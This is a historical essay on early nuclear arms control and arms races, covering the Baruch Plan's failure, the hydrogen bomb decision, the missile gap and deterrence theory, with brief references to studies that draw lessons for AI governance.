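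### Who would go first

A disagreement about sequence underlay the quarrel over punishment. The United States would give up its weapons only after inspection was in place, and the Soviet Union would accept inspection only after disarmament. Neither position was unreasonable, given what each country stood to lose at each step.

| Step | What the United States risked | What the Soviet Union risked |
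|---|---|---|
| Opening talks | Losing the diplomatic leverage of the bomb; raising public hopes it could not meet | Losing leverage by offering cooperation first |
| Sharing science and surveying resources | Speeding up the Soviet programme; revealing how few bombs it had | Revealing its mines and plants to a country that still had bombs and could walk away |
| Handing plants to the Authority | Losing its lead in production | Giving up its own bomb before it had one, to a body it expected Americans to run |
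| American disarmament, at the end | Facing a larger Soviet army without the bomb, and perhaps a hidden Soviet programme | Little that was new, though American engineers would still know how to build bombs |
| American disarmament first, as Gromyko proposed | The same dangers, before inspectors could detect cheating | Almost nothing |

The American fear of helping the Soviet programme had some basis. In 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale. They had already benefited from an official American history of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

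Soviet fears about the survey were better founded than they may have seemed to negotiators in New York. During the years of the American monopoly, several prominent generals, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States never tried it, partly because the public was war-weary, the American stockpile was tiny, and planners did not know where the targets were. An honest survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them much of that information.

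Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, put the Soviet case to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda* made a related complaint, that the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

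One possible compromise would have been for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the survey began. That would have met *Pravda*'s complaint, but the exchange would still have been unequal because only the American concession could be reversed. If the deal collapsed, the United States could resume production and would still know where the Soviet plants were.

### Which explanation carries the most weight

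Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. That seems right, but the causes they discuss do not all have the same implications for later rivals.

American domestic politics damaged the plans for international control. Reports of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned the public towards military control of the bomb. The scientists who might have scrutinised the international plan spent much of that year lobbying over a bill on who would run atomic energy at home. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress, and soon regretted it. A better negotiator might have dropped the fight over the veto, but he would still have had to persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection before the United States disarmed.

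Secrecy also did less obvious harm by protecting a bad estimate from criticism. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's good uranium, and because that effort was itself secret, few people could question the assumption. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned as early as September 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years. A monopoly that will last until the 1960s is worth much more than one that will end in 1949, so Groves's error led Washington to overvalue what it would be giving up. Still, the truth might not have led to a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about Soviet progress might instead have strengthened the case for a preventive war.

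Stalin's attitude is the strongest reason to think that international control would have failed whatever the Americans offered. Historians believe that, with his own bomb programme under way, he was unlikely to accept any form of it. He did not seem to fear an arms race either. Forty years later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin may have wanted the bomb regardless of what the Americans did, in which case no offer could have worked. But if he wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs, a more convincing offer might have made some difference. Gromyko's recollection cannot settle which it was, and the Americans never made an offer that would have tested it.

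The Soviet Union feared inspection partly because it was a secretive dictatorship that did not want foreigners to see how its people lived. But the problem did not depend entirely on Stalin, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an arrangement that would have avoided this. The same problem could prevent a deal between two governments that sincerely wanted one, so it is a more useful lesson for other technologies than Baruch's vanity or the spy scandal.

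*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, attributes the failure mainly to the inequality between the United States and the Soviet Union. As Hatz reports their argument, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's technological lead. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which they think became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

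The *Pravda* article and Wallace's letter both support this reading of how the plan looked from Moscow. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because it implies that a fairer plan might have succeeded, and Stalin's commitment to his own bomb is a reason to doubt that. The comparison with the later treaty is also loose, because the requirement to go without nuclear weapons in that treaty mostly applied to other countries, while Baruch was asking the Soviet Union itself to go without them.

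1946 may not have been a fair test of the hopeful view, because the people in charge were not frightened enough. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade ahead and expected the United States to stay in front. But knowing about the danger did not make people favour control. Groves told a public hearing in 1945 that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties, and a few months later he told Congress that without an enforceable ban the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons.

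More fear among the leaders would not have solved the problem of which side had to act first either. It would have given Stalin more reason to want an agreement, but also more reason to hide his plants from American bombers, and it would have made Truman worry more about a hidden Soviet bomb. Widespread alarm in 1945 and 1946 led the US government to propose international ownership of an entire industry, which it would hardly have considered in ordinary times. But the alarm did not settle which government would bear the risk of the other cheating, and each wanted the other to bear it.

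## How fear of a rival's lead drove the decisions to build

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused its atomic programme while diplomats argued over international control in 1946, because each thought that falling behind would be more dangerous than carrying on. The same belief had led the United States to start its bomb project, when the rival was Germany, and it later drove work on the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. Fear of nuclear war gives a government some reason to want fewer weapons on both sides, but fear of a rival's lead gives it a reason to build, and that reason is stronger when the weapon is more destructive.

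### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. Many of those who pressed the American and British governments to act were refugees from Hitler, who knew how good their former colleagues in Germany were but had little other information about German work on a bomb. In his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Albert Einstein gave one solid clue, that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In Britain in 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls pointed out that no shelter could protect a city's people from such a bomb. They thought the best response was to threaten retaliation with another, so they wanted work to begin even if Britain never meant to attack with one.

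Roosevelt approved a full American programme in October 1941, before Germany had decided whether to pursue a bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the catastrophic-risk researchers Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, dates the German decision to June 1942, when Hitler ruled out an all-out effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German programme expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms factories needed the raw materials and workers. Historians often describe a more gradual retreat, in which the German army had lost interest by early 1942 and Speer dropped the idea over the summer. Either way, Germany was left with a modest reactor project that never achieved a chain reaction.

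The Americans took more than two years to find this out. In November 1944, a team of investigators following the Allied armies into Strasbourg found German physicists' papers showing how little progress they had made. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer answered that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

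Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, is the only scientist known to have resigned because the Germans had given up their own bomb project. In an essay published forty years later, he recalled that most of his colleagues told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. According to an article from the Federation of American Scientists (1994), Oppenheimer had another motive. He felt that only the bomb's use on Japan would make the public understand the danger well enough to prevent a later nuclear war. These are recollections and opinions, but they agree that fear of Germany got the project started and that by late 1944 the people running it had other reasons to finish.

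### Stalin's order of August 1945

Soviet scientists had run a small atomic programme since 1943, and Stalin's spies had told him about the Manhattan Project before Truman knew of it, but Stalin gave the work limited resources until Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, his government set up a special committee under Beria that could take whatever people and materials it needed. Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, repeats a second-hand account in which Stalin told his officials that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to stop economising and work on a grand scale.

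The American lead that Stalin feared was real. The United States had built the atomic bomb, dropped it on two cities and was making more. Its stockpile was tiny, but Stalin could not count on it staying that way, and even a few bombs would have been enough to worry him if the danger he saw was American pressure in negotiations.

American experts misread Stalin for years. In June 1952 an unnamed specialist on the Soviet Union told a State Department panel that Moscow had probably underestimated atomic weapons just after the war, according to minutes sent with the *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952). He had heard reports that senior Soviet officials regarded the bomb as useful only for terrorising civilians. Stalin's public scorn for the bomb had evidently been convincing. The CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic test, nearly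 four years after the test actually took place. Having earlier overrated a German programme that barely existed, the Americans underrated a Soviet one that had first call on the country's resources.

### The hydrogen bomb: the case against

The Soviet test of August 1949 shocked Washington into reviewing its whole programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, had to decide whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* (1949), the commissioners told the president that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more, and that they could not agree on whether to pursue it.

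They had asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October. The eight members present opposed only the Super. Their report begins by calling for studies of how to make more uranium and plutonium for fission bombs, and for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons.

Some of the Committee's reasons were technical. A fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. The Committee still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Once ignition worked, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The Committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, but could not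 say whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to make the Super, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped to set an example. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians did, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

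Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, used even stronger moral language, but the commitment they proposed depended on the Soviet Union, whereas the majority's plan required the United States to hold back whatever Moscow did. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, which would have shown whether Moscow was willing to hold back too. They thought the United States would very probably detect another power's test even without inspectors.

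### The replies and Truman's decision

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wrote to Truman in November that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, told the Secretary of Defense that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. In January they dismissed renouncing it as "foolhardy altruism". The Committee thought the bomb's enormous power made it too dangerous to build, but the Chiefs thought that same power made it too dangerous for the United States to go without one.

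Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb since the war, lobbied scientists and members of Congress to build it. His distrust of Moscow was partly personal, because the Soviet police had jailed his friend Lev Landau, a physicist and once an ardent communist, in 1938. Teller later said that by 1940 he had "every reason to dislike and distrust the Soviets" (quoted in Gorelik, 2020, *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*).

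On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes. As participants later told it, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that the United States then had no choice. This exchange left out most of what the Committee had written. Its majority had accepted that the Russians might succeed and had explained why the United States could live with that. If the participants remembered the meeting correctly, Truman treated the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb as enough reason to pursue an American one.

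### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet physicists under Yakov Zeldovich had been studying a design they called the Tube since 1946, and the effort became a crash programme in June 1948, according to Gorelik, a historian of Soviet physics. That month the authorities set up a second group, which included the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov. He had turned down weapons work twice, but in 1948, he wrote in memoirs quoted on sakharov.space, "I was no longer given a choice". Within months he invented a different design, the Layer Cake, which wrapped layers of fusion fuel around a fission bomb.

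Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union could try to build a hydrogen bomb. They did not know that it had been trying for more than a year, or that half the effort was going into a design, called the Tube, that would not work. The Tube came from an early American design that Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. In 1950, soon after Truman's order, the Americans learned that the design did not work. The Soviets learned this only at the end of 1953.

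Gorelik also reports that a detailed message from Fuchs in the spring of 1948 led Stalin to speed up the Soviet work. At that time the Americans had only a small group thinking about the Super, so if Gorelik is right, Moscow began its crash programme in response to an American effort that had hardly begun. Washington began its own crash programme after the Soviets tested a fission bomb, not a hydrogen bomb like the Super.

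Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued in a secret paper of May 1952 that Klaus Fuchs's spying had probably helped the Russians little with the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that the promising new design was almost the opposite of the one Fuchs knew, and that Teller had found it in 1951 largely by accident. Bethe warned that a public American effort would make the Russians work harder on a weapon that Americans had every reason to dread. Teller replied in August that his discovery was a fairly slight change to ideas already known in 1946, so the Russians might well be ahead.

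Gorelik thinks Teller was closer to the truth, but the Soviet record supports each man on a different point. Fuchs's information misled Zeldovich's group, as Bethe had guessed. But Sakharov independently reached the successful design about three years after Teller, so Bethe was wrong to think the idea was a stroke of genius that no one else could repeat.

| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
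| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | "Mike", a test apparatus of about 80 tons, far too heavy to be a practical bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | Sakharov's Layer Cake, light enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Castle Bravo, a design that could be made into a bomb |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | A bomb on the new principle, dropped from an aircraft |

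The Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to Mike three years after the Americans did. The Layer Cake came only nine months after Mike, which makes Truman's haste look prudent, but it worked on a different principle and had a twenty-fifth of Mike's power. Two weeks after Mike, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of about half a megaton, slightly more powerful than the Layer Cake. Even if the Americans had never worked on the Super, they would have had a match for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Committee had been basically right.

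### Could a ban on testing have held?

In April 1952, while engineers were preparing the Mike test, Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer as chairman and Vannevar Bush. At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested that the two sides could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. Neither side could hide such an explosion, so the United States would know whether Moscow had kept its word without inspecting Soviet territory. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush offered this only as an illustration. One official still disliked it, because the United States was insisting that disclosure and verification come first, and an agreement without inspectors would suggest that neither was essential.

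By September the consultants had turned the illustration into a recommendation to put off the test and seek a mutual ban. They argued that a successful American test would show the Russians that the bomb was possible and make them hurry to match it. They added that the West had more large cities for hydrogen bombs to destroy, and that its lead in fission bombs was big enough to risk waiting. A note of 5 September in the Truman Library (1952) shows that they asked Acheson whether they should report at all, because they feared journalists might get hold of the report.

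Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, gave the main reply, which was that the Russians would use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break it by testing first. He also hoped that an American lead might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement. Thomas Murray, one of the atomic energy commissioners, wanted to test first and negotiate afterwards. He drafted a *Memorandum for the National Security Council* (Murray, 1952) saying that a successful test would provide a "unique opportunity" to offer talks on international control.

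The National Security Council dismissed the consultants' idea in October, and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, and Barton Bernstein, the historian who has studied the episode most closely, has little doubt that he would have turned it down.

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, published an essay in 1982 calling the episode a missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. He was defending a proposal he had worked on, but the case for it is better than its reception in Washington suggests.

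A test ban would have avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither country would have had to open its mines and plants to the other. Cheating would also have brought little immediate advantage. American planners expected to need about eighteen months after Mike to stockpile any hydrogen bombs, so a Soviet test would probably have given some warning before usable weapons followed. The warning would have been shorter if the device was already small enough for an aircraft. Meanwhile, the United States would have had hundreds of fission bombs and its own designs ready to test. Nitze was right that the Russians could have caught up in design work, but the Committee had judged in 1949 that calculation alone could not show whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

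The ban's weak point was deciding what counted as a hydrogen bomb. Both countries would have gone on testing fission bombs, some of which used a little fusion fuel to boost the explosion. The Committee strongly favoured boosting. The Layer Cake fell between the two types, and the Soviet government could have called it a large fission bomb. Analysts could learn a good deal from the debris of an explosion, but a ban would still have needed a limit on yield or an agreed definition, which would have meant negotiating with Stalin's government.

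Sakharov thought the Soviet government would never have cooperated. He wrote in 1989 that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up. They would have seen any American halt either as "a cunning, deceptive, distracting maneuver" or as stupidity or weakness, and exploited it at once. By then Sakharov had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on human rights and had publicly opposed Teller on missile defence, so he had no obvious wish to flatter Teller. The specialist on the Soviet Union who spoke to the panel in June 1952 likewise expected Moscow to build larger weapons "in any case", so he saw no reason to delay American work on them.

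This testimony weakens the case of the Committee's majority more than it weakens Bundy's. Sakharov was describing how the Soviets would have responded if the Americans had stopped developing the weapon, which was roughly what the majority had wanted. A mutual ban on tests would have left both sides free to do research, and a Soviet leader who took the offer for weakness could have exploited it only by setting off an explosion that the Americans would detect. Sakharov was also a young physicist with no part in high policy at the time, so his judgement of what Stalin would have done is an informed guess.

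I would be too generous to Bundy if I ended my reading of this evidence there, because countries still have to sign a ban, even one that is easy to police.

A ban in 1952 was improbable, mainly because neither government wanted one. Stalin showed no interest in signing, and nobody in Washington with the power to offer a ban wanted to do so. If both governments had wanted one, they could probably have monitored each other well enough to maintain it. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test, and his successors might have been easier to deal with, although they went ahead with the Layer Cake test that August.

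### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials feared a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have enough ICBMs to destroy American bombers on the ground and the United States would have too few to retaliate.

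They had little hard evidence, and their forecasts differed widely. The 1960 figures below come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figure comes from a later memorandum published by the State Department. The September figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies.

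| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Reconnaissance satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960, did much to lower the estimates. Even the Army and Navy, which had been sceptical in 1960, had guessed at least double the true number. The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest estimate each time.

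Belfield and Ruhl use a still lower number from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND. They quote him as saying that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The September estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers, but adds that the Soviet Union might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few of them. The difference hardly matters to the argument, because even twenty-five missiles could not have disarmed the United States.

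The Soviet Union had so few ICBMs because, the intelligence agencies concluded, its leaders had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and press on with a better one. It was still competing with the United States. The agencies believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and it also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

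The United States, meanwhile, had sped up its own missile programmes after Sputnik, and Kennedy had warned in his 1960 campaign of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. His government learned in its first year that the United States was ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM, by 1967. Many historians think the Soviet Union's actual disadvantage was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

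### Racing against a rival who is not racing

Belfield and Ruhl compare the fear of a German bomb with the fear of a missile gap. In both cases, they argue, gifted and well-meaning people believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy and rushed to build a terrible weapon. They accept that the scientists of 1942 were right to act on what they knew. They advise gathering better intelligence about what a rival is doing, and listening to dissenters, before rushing to build.

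The advice would not have helped Stalin in August 1945, because a sober look at American capabilities would have shown that the United States had the bomb and he did not. It might not have changed Truman's mind in January 1950 either, since better intelligence would have revealed the Soviet crash programme as well as its mistakes. In both cases the rival really was working on the weapon, and a government that wanted to avoid a race would have needed an agreement as well as better information.

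Scepticism about a rival's build-up can also be mistaken. American analysts expected too many Soviet missiles in 1960, and then too few. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, analysts in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers.

Still, the mistaken races and the real ones are connected. Belfield and Ruhl point out that without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. The Soviet bomb then prompted the United States to build the hydrogen bomb. The mistaken fear of a German bomb therefore helped create justified fears in Moscow and then in Washington. This is a security dilemma with an unusual beginning, because Germany never built the weapon that the United States had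 feared.

Better intelligence might have kept fear of a rival's lead from driving these decisions if it had come early enough. The American bomb was months from completion when the government learned in late 1944 that Germany had failed to build one, and the Minuteman programme was well under way when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. The government continued both programmes. By then, officials had found other uses for the weapons and had come to see their lead as worth keeping.

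## How deterrence turned the danger into a reason to build

The most important of those other uses was deterrence. A bomb that its owner never means to drop can still be worth having if it makes a rival afraid to attack, and the better the rival understands what the bomb would do, the more afraid he will be. Officials who relied on deterrence therefore had no reason to expect that a shared fear of nuclear war would make their weapons less useful. A Soviet leader who had read Kurchatov's 1954 memorandum, which estimated that a hundred large hydrogen bombs might end life on earth, would have been much easier to deter than one who believed that atomic bombs only frightened people with weak nerves.

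### Brodie's case for retaliation

The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out this reasoning in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), within a year of Hiroshima. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A government that expected to lose its own cities hours or days after destroying its enemy's would not think any victory worth the loss. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie wrote that the American military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

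He was not arguing for a large arsenal, because he thought it would make relatively little difference which power had more bombs if both would suffer incalculable destruction. He also did not claim that the bomb had made war impossible. He expected it to encourage aggression if a country could use it without fear of retaliation.

The same reasoning made Brodie wary of disarmament. If countries agreed to give up their bombs and one of them secretly kept a few, it would have a monopoly and could attack without fear. He thought few situations could be more disastrous, and he wanted any control system to be practically 100 per cent effective. None of the inspection schemes of 1946 could have guaranteed that. But when both sides are heavily armed, a few hidden bombs change very little. A government that dreaded nuclear war could therefore reasonably prefer an armed standoff to a disarmament treaty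 it could not fully verify.

### Wohlstetter's vulnerable bombers

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after an attack, which may be a small fraction of the weapons it owns. By the late 1950s many politicians and writers had concluded that war between the superpowers was nearly obsolete because both had the bomb, but Wohlstetter thought they had overlooked this. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers stood in strong shelters at ten different places, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

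He listed six hurdles for a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive a first attack and retaliate. The force must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. American bombers looked vulnerable to a first attack. They spent about 4 per cent of their time in the air, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars to buy and run for five years.

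Wohlstetter also questioned whether fear of destruction would always hold an enemy back. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. In a bad enough crisis, its leaders might see a surprise attack as less risky than waiting, especially if they expected an American one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied how such expectations can feed on each other, and asked whether this could happen to two rational players who both understood their predicament.

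Weapons that need not be fired quickly make this less likely. Robert McNamara (1962), Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, pointed out that bombers had to take off on warning because they could not ride out an attack. The United States was under little pressure to fire its submarine-launched Polaris missiles until it had made a final decision to destroy their targets.

Wohlstetter thought that people who wanted to match the enemy's forces misunderstood the problem, and that seeking safety in "brute numbers" would probably be unaffordable. But an air force could easily take his essay as an argument for expansion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on the essay, concludes that deterrent strength must be overwhelming, not marginal. Wohlstetter had also expected Soviet striking power to grow rapidly, but that growth came more slowly than he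 feared, as American officials discovered when the missile gap turned out to be imaginary.

### The second-strike arithmetic

The number of weapons a country could deliver in retaliation is a simple product:

weapons held × share surviving a first strike × share that work and arrive = weapons delivered

Suppose a government wants to be able to deliver 400 warheads, and expects 80 per cent of its surviving missiles to work and arrive. Each missile carries one warhead and sits in a concrete silo. The rival aims one warhead at each silo, which destroys the silo if it lands within half a mile. A standard approximation gives the share of silos that survive as one half raised to the power (*R*/*C*)², where *R* is the half-mile lethal radius and *C* is the engineers' measure of accuracy, the distance of the target within which half of the warheads land.

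| Half the rival's warheads land within | Share of silos surviving | Missiles needed to deliver 400 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 84% | 595 |
| ½ mile | 50% | 1,000 |
| ¼ mile | 6% | 8,000 |

Nobody in this example wants a war. The rival's engineers might have improved the guidance because that is their job. But a government that plans for what the rival could do, rather than what it seems to intend, will want more missiles. When it builds them, the rival's planners will see a larger force that could be aimed at their own silos.

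Accuracy matters more than explosive power in this calculation. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reports a Pentagon rule of thumb that making a missile 20 per cent more accurate is equivalent to doubling the force of its warhead. This is because the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield therefore extends that distance by only 26 per cent, and reducing the miss distance by about a fifth has the same effect.

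American officials made calculations of this kind about the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated*, a newspaper report from May 1969, describes a forecast by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. If the Soviet Union built 500 SS-9s with three warheads each by 1975, he said, perhaps fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American ICBMs would survive an attack. Foster was defending President Nixon's decision to build anti-missile defences around the silos, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s.

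The last row of the example shows why adding missiles is a poor response to an accurate enemy. It also assumes that the rival would buy 8,000 warheads to match the 8,000 silos, an outcome neither side would be likely to want. Hiding the missiles is usually cheaper. In his proposals for the 1968 budget, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara compared the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload that would survive an attack and work. For the land-based Minuteman, it was $6.9 million after a light attack but $62 million after a heavy one. For the submarine-based Polaris, it was $31.8 million in both cases. The United States already had Polaris submarines, and McNamara had told Johnson in 1965 that the Soviet Union could not destroy them at sea. Fear of Soviet accuracy was therefore a good reason to have submarines, but a much weaker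 reason for the size of the rest of the arsenal.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government's threat to retaliate if its own cities are destroyed is fairly easy to believe, but a threat to start a nuclear war over West Berlin is harder to believe because the government would be choosing its own ruin. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a government that cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still threaten to do something that might lead to one.

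Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, he is more persuasive, but only because he has put both of them in real danger. Schelling also imagined a slower version, in which a government starts a process that carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for both sides every week until its opponent gives in. The threat is believable because nobody would wholly control the final decision to go to war.

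Schelling thought something similar happened in crises whether or not anyone planned it. When Soviet leaders put pressure on the West, American forces went on alert, and forces on alert are more likely to blunder into war through a false alarm or a misunderstanding. Soviet leaders who understood this had a reason to be careful even if they were sure the Americans would never deliberately attack. He saw the Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so the danger grew as an invader moved from one to the next.

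Schelling generally wanted the likelihood of accidental war to be as low as possible. But he argued that deterrence makes governments cautious partly because accidents are possible, so a government that removed all risk of losing control would also lose some of its power to frighten. On this theory, people who share a fear of catastrophe have the difficult task of using that fear to bargain without causing the catastrophe.

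### How much destruction was enough

McNamara tried to limit what deterrence required. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), his draft memorandum to President Johnson, defined "assured destruction" as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after absorbing a first strike. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy, the standard he settled on was the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

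His analysts estimated the damage that different numbers of one-megaton-equivalent warheads would do. The first two rows below come from the State Department, and the others from McNamara's January 1968 statement to Congress. The last column shows the added deaths per added warhead.

| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
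|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 32,500 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 17,500 |

Beyond about 400 warheads, the attacker runs out of large cities, so each further warhead kills far fewer people and adds little to the damage to industry. Two hundred warheads would have met the standard, but McNamara's department based its costs on delivering 400.

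Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon office that made these estimates, and his colleague Wayne Smith later described the standard as a judgement by the Secretary of Defense that the president and Congress accepted. The standard seems to have been based more on the shape of the curve than on any study of what Soviet leaders feared losing. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities. If he was right, a few dozen weapons that were sure to reach their targets would have been enough to deter Soviet leaders.

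The Soviet Union could also destroy the United States. In his 1965 memorandum, McNamara estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1970 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans, and that the Soviet reply to an American first strike would kill 90 to 95 million. Strategists call it mutual assured destruction when each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, popularised the phrase because its initials spelled MAD.

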